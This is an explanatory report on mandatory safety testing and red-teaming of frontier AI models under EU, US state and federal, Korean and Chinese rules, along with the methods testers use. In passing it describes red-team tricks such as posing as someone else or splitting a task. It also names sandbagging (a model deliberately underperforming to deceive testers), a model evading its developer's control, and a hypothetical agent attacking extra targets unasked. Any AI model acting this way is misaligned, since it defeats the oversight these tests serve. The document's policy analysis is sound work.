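# Mandatory safety testing and red-teaming of advanced AI models, and the place of misuse in AI law

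## What do safety evaluation, red-teaming and misuse mean?

Mandatory safety testing requires the developers of the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities and weak protections, usually before release, and often to share the results with a government or the public. Much of this testing concerns misuse, which is harm that a person causes on purpose with a model's help, such as breaking into a computer network or making a weapon. Since taking up the idea in 2023, governments have tried voluntary pledges, a federal reporting duty in the United States, and laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois, described in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The tests go by several names, and lawmakers have often used one name for different activities.

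### Frontier models, training compute and open weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. General-purpose means that the same model can write code, answer chemistry questions and draft letters, so a program that only plays chess does not count, however well it plays. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of safety pledges that companies signed, archived by AGORA, defines frontier AI as whatever matches or exceeds the most advanced models in existence. This relative definition is hard to enforce because a regulator has to be able to tell, ideally before training ends, whether a given model is covered.

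Many rules therefore rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) compares this threshold with an American one of 10^26, ten times as high. The reasoning, laid out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), is that larger training runs have produced more capable models, and that many capabilities serve harmful ends as well as useful ones. Compute is also practical to use because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards.

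Training compute has become a less reliable measure of what a model can do. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by writers from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, explains why. When the EU drafted its Act, 90 to 99% of training compute went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since improved models a great deal through later training in step-by-step reasoning, which uses far less compute. The paper estimates that OpenAI's o1 probably took less than a tenth more training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4o. Yet o1 scored 77% on a test of hard science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, partly because it was allowed to reason for longer.

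Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations. That count includes the later training stages, according to a clarification relayed by the forum user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. By December 2026, then, a threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of one leading developer's new models that year. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), drops the compute criterion altogether. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The drawback is that someone has to test a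 model before anyone knows whether the label applies.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine the model's outputs. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify the resulting "open-weight" model. A developer that hosts its own model can use safeguards, which are measures to stop or detect harmful use, such as filtering requests, monitoring accounts and withdrawing the model. It cannot apply these safeguards to copies that others have downloaded and run themselves, and users can retrain those copies to stop refusing harmful requests.

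### Three kinds of testing

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can perform or assist with a dangerous task. Testers set the safeguards aside because a refusal would hide the ability. They also have to give the model a fair chance to succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated computer network called "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model broke through until the testers let it process at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With a lower token limit, the testers would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked this ability.

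Red-teaming of safeguards tests whether someone can get the model to help with a forbidden task. The protections are back on, and the testers act as adversaries by rephrasing requests, lying about who they are, or splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) stresses attacking the whole product, including the software around the model, as a real attacker would. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, because a failed attempt shows only that these testers did not succeed in the time they had.

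An auditor checks whether the developer did what it said it would do. The standard is usually the developer's safety framework, a written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Auditors need records, staff and internal systems more than clever prompts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so that they can verify its safety practices. How much the public learns from such access depends on the terms. The evaluation organisation METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators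 had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and point out where the redactions mattered.

A capability evaluation, a red-team test and an audit can give different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a newspaper runs a weekly prize crossword, and a developer promises that its model will not solve it for contestants. Capability evaluators switch off the model's refusals and give it 50 old prize puzzles. It completes 46, so it fails because it has the ability. A red team then spends two weeks on the version with refusals on. Its members pose as the crossword editor and disguise clues as vocabulary questions, but they never get more than a handful of answers, so the model passes. An auditor then finds from the test log that the red team worked on the March version. The developer retrained the model in May and released it without a new test, although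 its policy promised one for every release. The developer fails the audit, and nobody knows whether the red team's result holds for the model that people are using. A weaker model could show the reverse pattern, failing the red-team test because it agrees to help the first contestant who asks, but passing the capability evaluation because its answers are wrong.

Lawmakers have not always distinguished between these activities. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined AI red-teaming as any "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". But it also asked for "red-team" results on whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop, which is a question about capability. If a law demands only "red-teaming", a developer could comply by spending a few days trying to trick the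 model, and no one would find out what it can do without its safeguards. The Seoul text archived by AGORA is clearer because it distinguishes between a model's capabilities, how well the measures meant to contain them work, and whether the company follows its own framework.

### Uplift and marginal risk

A capable model may still add little to what people can do without it. Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than with a stated alternative, such as web search. In the crossword example, suppose that readers using the model finish 14 puzzles out of 20, readers using web search finish 11, and readers with only a pencil finish 5. The uplift is 3 puzzles over web search and 9 over the pencil, so an uplift figure is meaningful only if the alternative is stated. Executive Order 14110 used a similar idea, "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts"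 to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but did not specify what to compare the model with.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and information make possible. An experiment can measure uplift, but estimating marginal risk also requires judging how many people would attempt the harm, how much damage they would do, and what else they could have used. A new model might give large uplift over web search but add little marginal risk if an equally capable open-weight model is already free to download. People disagree about whether that should excuse the new model.

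### Misuse, loss of control and structural harm

In 2019 analysts usually sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) accepted both categories but argued that they left something out. They described misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice. Accidents happen when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. For frontier models, the usual worry about accidents is loss of control, meaning harm from a model that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

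Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, in which technology changes the incentives that people and states face. Suppose AI made it much easier to find an enemy's missile submarines. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate might escalate early in a crisis. No one would have misused an AI system, no system would have malfunctioned, and the fighting might not involve AI at all. They compare the situation to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. The categories also call for different remedies. A government tries to prevent misuse by changing a malicious person's motives or access, and accidents by getting engineers to be more careful. One person behaving better barely reduces structural risk, so it requires institutions that change everyone's incentives at once.

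Real cases can be hard to classify. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although the crash had looked like a failure of its vision. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse, while the AI researcher Rohin Shah replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

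AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, make misuse even harder to separate from other kinds of risk. If a criminal tells an agent to break into one company and the agent goes on, unasked, to attack three more, the episode is both misuse and loss of control. If competition had also pushed the developer to cut its testing short, the episode would have a structural cause too. "Misuse" describes the last human act before the harm. Other causes may have contributed, and a law may be able to address those more easily than it can reach the criminal.

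### How testing became a policy instrument

Red-teaming is much older than AI. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The NSA brought the practice to computer security in the 1980s by having independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems. Majumdar and colleagues think AI red-teaming has lost part of the military practice, which challenged the assumptions behind a plan before anyone carried it out, because AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a model that a company has already built.

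OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). On 21 July 2023, seven companies made a public pledge at the White House to carry out internal and external red-teaming before major releases. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The testing topics in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) include misuse for weapons and hacking, but also bias and a model's capacity to copy itself. The pledge covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies meant it to last until regulation replaced it. For the companies that joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary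 AI Commitments* (2023) instead covered models more powerful than each company's own most advanced model.

Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October 2023 and made part of this compulsory. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to require developers to report on their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of their red-team tests. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Safeguards did not exempt a developer, because the order counted a model as dangerous even if users received it with protections.

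Until the government's standards institute, NIST, had written guidance on testing, the duty covered only the results of whatever red-teaming companies had done on a few topics, including biological weapons and software vulnerabilities, so a company that had done few tests had little to report. The reporting provision also did not make a model's release depend on the results.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another order that month required agencies to find and undo actions taken under the revoked order that hindered American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025). His June 2026 order brought back government testing before release, but only for developers who volunteer.

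International efforts also began with promises from companies. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024 three of them had not yet given the UK's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. At the next summit, on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu and France's Mistral, accepted the more detailed Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.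 The last promise sets a condition for release, which Biden's reporting duty did not, but the companies set the thresholds themselves and judge whether a model has crossed them.

Legislators who want to replace such promises with law face the factual question of what mandatory testing does to prevent misuse. They also face the political question of whether preventing misuse should be the main aim of AI law or one of several.

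## What must developers test under the law today?

The European Union has the most demanding rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, partly by attacking them as an adversary would. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that do not. California requires large developers to publish how they test and to follow what they publish. The US federal government invites companies to submit their models for testing but cannot require them to. The EU and California duties apply only if a model, or the company behind it, meets the law's definition.

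### Which models the EU covers

The AI Act sets two levels of duty for general-purpose models. Every provider, meaning a company that puts a model on the EU market, must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These duties are in Article 53. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, but only for models "with systemic risk". Some guides wrongly place this requirement in Article 53, which would extend it to every general-purpose model.

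The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the abilities of the most capable models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the number of people the model reaches or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale. Misuse is one source of such risk, but the definition does not require bad intent.

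Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model enters this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission may also designate a model that it judges equally capable or influential, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. According to the Commission's guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated. The Commission can change the compute threshold as technology develops, without new legislation.

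The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The testing duty may therefore not cover a powerful model that never leaves the laboratory, although companies that sign the EU's voluntary code also promise some checks during development.

### The duties in Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act lists four duties. A provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article does not specify particular tests, their duration or a pass mark.

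The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies much of this detail. Independent experts led the drafting over nine months. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, but signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from METR, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security, while Meta has declined. A company that does not sign must still meet all four duties. The Commission expects it to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and warns that it may face more requests for information and access to its models.

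The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out a full assessment that a signatory must complete before it puts a model on the market. The developer must first identify the model's risks, always considering four: help with CBRN attacks or accidents, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and loss of control. It must also look for other risks, such as threats to critical infrastructure, privacy or democratic processes, and write scenarios describing how each identified risk could lead to harm.

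The developer then analyses each risk. It gathers evidence from outside the model, for example on past incidents and on what competing models can do. It also tests the model using methods such as question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming and uplift studies, and it must allow for open-ended testing that could reveal unexpected results. It uses this evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, either as a number or as a label such as "moderate".

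An appendix sets standards for the tests themselves:

- Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. If a criminal would give the model hacking tools and days of computing time, a test with a short time limit and no tools does not meet the standard.
- They must reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.
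- They need adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods.
- They must test the safeguards under attack, in as much depth as the developer's safety argument depends on them.

These standards cover both capability evaluation and the red-teaming of safeguards, which Biden's 2023 executive order referred to by a single term. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions.

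Next, the developer compares the results with thresholds it has set itself, which the Code calls systemic risk tiers. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer must also add a safety margin, because its tests may have missed an ability and its safeguards may fail.

Suppose a developer sets a tier that a model reaches if it can break into a simulated company network in half of all attempts. Its new model succeeds in 41 attempts out of 100. The testers think a patient attacker with better tools might add 10 percentage points, so the developer treats the success rate as 51%, which puts the model in the tier. The developer must then put in place the safeguards its policy prescribes for that tier. The Code would not outright forbid another developer from setting the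 tier at 80%, but that developer would have to justify the figure to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

The developer may go ahead if the risks are acceptable by its own criteria. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Possible safeguards include filtering requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. They must be robust enough for the way the developer releases the model, which is harder to achieve for an open-weight model.

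Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a report before the model goes on the market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. After release, the developer must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents. The deadline is 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

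Developers do not have to repeat the full assessment for every update. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer", and skip outside evaluation, if it expects no new kind of danger, the model scores no higher than an earlier "safe reference model" on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, and it knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. This exemption avoids unnecessary work when, for example, a company retrains a model to write better French. Its weakness is that any model already on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think it unsafe.

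CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter's minimum standard goes far beyond current industry practice. Developers still decide initially how much risk is acceptable, but a regulator receives their reasoning and can challenge it. That oversight is the biggest improvement over the companies' own promises, such as those made in Seoul in 2024.

### When the EU rules apply and who enforces them

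Secondary sources give different starting dates for these rules, partly because the Act came into application in stages. The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them started on 2 August 2026, the date given for the EU AI Act's *Article 92*. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A second source of confusion is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Reports that Brussels had delayed the AI Act were correct about those systems, but the amending law did not change the testing duties for general-purpose models or the fines for breaking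 them.

The AI Office can start by asking a provider for documents and information, and it sent its first such requests in August 2026. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* (European Commission consolidated text) lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even when it does not suspect the provider of breaking a rule. To carry out an evaluation, it may request access through an API (the interface other software uses to reach the model) or other technical means, including source code. According to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, draft procedural rules would also let officials inspect the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it.

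If the Commission is not satisfied, it can request changes under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's consolidated text. It can request safeguards when an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, and it can request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model where that is necessary and appropriate. Under *Article 101* of the same text, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, withholds access or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

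These powers are useful only if the AI Office has people who can check a developer's reasoning. In 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter urged the European Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to recruit technical specialists faster and at higher pay. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had attracted experts from leading laboratories even though it had no regulation to enforce.

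The Digital Omnibus also added a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, and also systems from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical modification, if the provider has not installed reasonable and adequate safeguards. It has no compute threshold, so it covers small image generators too. The rule does not prescribe a test, but a provider can hardly know whether its safeguards work without trying to get around them. For child sexual abuse material, that attempt could itself be a crime, so the European Union lists red-teaming to check compliance among the legitimate activities that a defence under national law may protect.

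### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with third parties and secures its model weights. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law does not prescribe a test, but it makes the framework binding, and a developer that departs from its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, as Kodama and Chen explain. SB 53 therefore mainly requires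 developers to publish, but a developer that promises tests in its framework must carry them out.

The law limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with CBRN weapons or a model evading the control of its developer or user. Cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft count only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

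That last condition may exclude some misuse. If a gang uses a model to write attack code and directs every step of an attack on a hospital's network, a person is supervising the model throughout, so the attack may not fit the definition, however much damage it does. The EU's Code would cover such an attack if it were large enough, because its category includes "enabling" sophisticated attacks, whoever directs them.

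Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This requirement is more specific than the EU's, and it matters more when a company keeps its strongest models for internal use.

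New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed it in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Some summaries say it took effect in 2026 because the original bill allowed only 90 days after signature, before the governor and legislature agreed on the later date. The act resembles SB 53 but requires a more detailed framework, and developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. RAISE also leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

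Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, also requires developers to publish a framework but goes further on testing. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, Illinois requires a third-party evaluation, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used one.

One argument for regulating mainly through publication is that testing methods change quickly, so a law that named today's tests would soon require companies to run obsolete ones. The American Enterprise Institute favours compulsory disclosure as a first step because detailed rules cannot keep pace with AI. Publication also lets researchers and journalists compare companies, whereas much of what the EU receives is confidential.

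The weakness of binding promises is that they encourage companies to promise less. A company that commits to 20 tests can break the law by skipping one, so it is safer to commit only to "appropriate evaluation". California lists the topics that a framework must cover, but a framework that covers them vaguely might still be legal. California's fines are also small for the companies concerned. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of €300 million in Europe, but $1 million per violation in California.

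The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration has asked Congress for a federal law with light requirements that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the duties remain in force unless a court or Congress removes them.

### The federal order of June 2026

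The Trump administration came close to requiring tests before release. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then said the White House was studying an order that would require models with serious security implications to be proven safe before their public release.

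Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, is much weaker. A developer may give the government early access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and officials test its hacking ability against classified benchmarks. A developer can decline without penalty, and one that takes part can release its model whatever the tests show. The order also bars officials from using it to require a federal licence for release.

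Unlike public benchmarks, classified ones prevent developers from training on the questions, whether deliberately or by accident. They also let testers use real knowledge of weaknesses in government systems. But outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are any good, and a company may not learn exactly why its model counts as dangerous.

Voluntary testing has nevertheless become common among the largest American developers. CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Companies have commercial reasons to cooperate because the government is also a customer. But the government may most want to examine models from the companies most likely to refuse, and the order gives officials no recourse if they do.

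The government can also use export controls to restrict who has access to a model. On 12 June, ten days after the order, it issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and a related Anthropic model, Fable. Testing of both models remained voluntary under federal law.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers whose systems exceed a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, to set up a way to respond to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the science ministry. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions on how advanced and risky the system is. The law requires an assessment but does not specify adversarial tests. Fines cannot exceed 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government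 promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Under a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers sampled must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Neither the EU nor the American states set pass marks like these. However, the tests mostly concern unlawful or politically sensitive content, so a model could pass them all and still be highly capable of hacking.

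The table compares the main rules. Illinois follows the Californian pattern, apart from its compulsory outside evaluation.

| Rule | Who is covered | Which harms | What testing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models presumed (above 10^25 FLOP) or designated to pose systemic risk | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and other systemic risks | Evaluation and adversarial testing required by law; details in a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
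| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; main duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Mass-casualty or billion-dollar incidents involving CBRN, autonomous crime or cyberattack, or loss of control | Whatever the developer's published framework promises | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | As in California, with a more detailed framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
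| US Executive Order 14409 | Models the NSA director designates | Hacking | Voluntary government tests | None |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Advanced systems above 10^26 FLOP | Risks to life, safety and basic rights | Risk assessment; method left open | 30 million won |
| China, Interim Measures | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion | Mainly unlawful or politically sensitive content | Question banks with fixed pass marks | Suspension of the service |

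### What a compute threshold catches

Four of the rules in the table depend on training compute: those of the EU, California, New York and South Korea. For the main stage of training, a common approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It performs about four more to work out how the parameters should change, for a total of about six.

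Take a model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but 36% of California's. The EU would presume that the model posed systemic risk, so its provider would have to meet all the duties in Article 55. California would not count it as a frontier model. To pass California's threshold, the developer would have to train the model on about 42 trillion tokens or add a great deal of later training, which SB 53 also counts.

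The model's design can also change the answer. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used 40 billion of its 400 billion, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds, although the company could still advertise it as a 400-billion-parameter model.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, which exposes a gap in California's SB 53. Anthropic remains covered as a company if it has trained even one model above that threshold. But in the statutory text that Kodama and Chen quote, the required framework and the duty to report incidents apply to a developer's "frontier models", and a model below the threshold is not one. On that reading, most of the year's new Claude models fell outside the law's central duties, even though it was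 written with companies like Anthropic in mind. Anthropic may test them anyway, but SB 53 would not require it to.

The EU's lower threshold has the opposite problem, which is that it may cover too many models. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter drafted it on the assumption that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, most of them well behind the best, and suggested, among other things, updating the threshold. Raising it looks riskier now because, by Kaplan's figures, a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded some of the most capable models of 2026. As training methods improve, no fixed compute threshold can separate the strongest models from the rest for long.

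Compute can still serve as a first filter, since developers can calculate it in advance. A short capability test could then decide which models need the full assessment. The AI Act already allows something similar, since the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold and can add benchmarks to the criteria. The chairs also wanted a quick and reliable way for providers to show that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced. To do the same, California's legislature would have to change the definition of a frontier model or apply the duties to every new model from a company above a certain size.

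## How do testers measure whether a model helps people do harm?

Testers measure something safer than real harm, such as answers to exam questions or success at a harmless laboratory task, because they cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon. They then infer what a malicious person could do with the model. The main methods, in rough order of increasing cost and realism, are question sets, probing by experts, simulated tasks, and controlled trials that compare people with and without the model. Most of the laws in force let developers choose which method to use, although the same model can look dangerous by one method and almost useless by another.

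### Question sets

A question set is an exam with fixed answers. Testers give it to the model, ideally with the model's safeguards off, and compare the score with that of human experts. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks about practical laboratory problems and includes images. Test-takers must mark every correct statement in a list, which helps explain why experts averaged only 22%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 57%, according to its system card, the report Anthropic publishes with each new model.

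A low score is fairly reassuring, because a model that knows less than a specialist cannot easily replace one. According to METR (2026), companies could use such scores to help rule out danger until early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. A high score is harder to interpret, because the user still has to get the knowledge from the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write these questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

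A test can also score answers wrongly. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can design DNA that would get past the security checks of companies that make DNA to order. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it planned to drop this test because the automatic grader could reject designs that might work and accept some that would not.

Good question sets can be expensive to create. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology test, $2.9 million. Developers can rerun these tests on every new model, but models now tend to overtake the experts within months.

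### Expert probing

In expert probing, specialists talk freely with the model and judge how much it would help someone cause harm. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited more than a dozen experts, including virologists and biosecurity researchers. They scored the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The median score was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

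Anthropic had decided to treat a median score of 2 as a meaningful sign that the model could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The standard for new weapons that could do more harm than any past catastrophe was higher: at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had to give a 4. The model met the first standard but not the second. Anthropic still found it hard to be confident about the first, and applied the corresponding safeguards.

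Experts can find problems that exam questions don't cover. They found that Mythos Preview favoured complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and that it stated guesses as confidently as established facts. But nobody in such an exercise does the same work without the model, so the uplift score is an expert's opinion of how much the model helps, and these opinions can differ widely. When three chemistry experts probed Mythos 5.1, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it an uplift score of 0.

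The experts' own knowledge also affects the result. Several of those who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that this may be because people don't notice errors outside their field. An expert who gets a workable plan out of a model may have supplied judgement that a novice lacks. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, written largely at Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue that probing can prove that a dangerous ability exists. But they say testers need a comparison group to find out whether the model reliably improves what non-experts can do.

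### Simulated tasks and the case of Mythos

In a simulated task, testers give the model tools and let it act. *ABC-Bench* (2026) does this with tasks that require both biology and software skills, on which the leading models match or exceed human experts. The method suits hacking better than biology because a simulated computer network runs the same kind of software as a real one, while a simulated laboratory leaves out the manual work.

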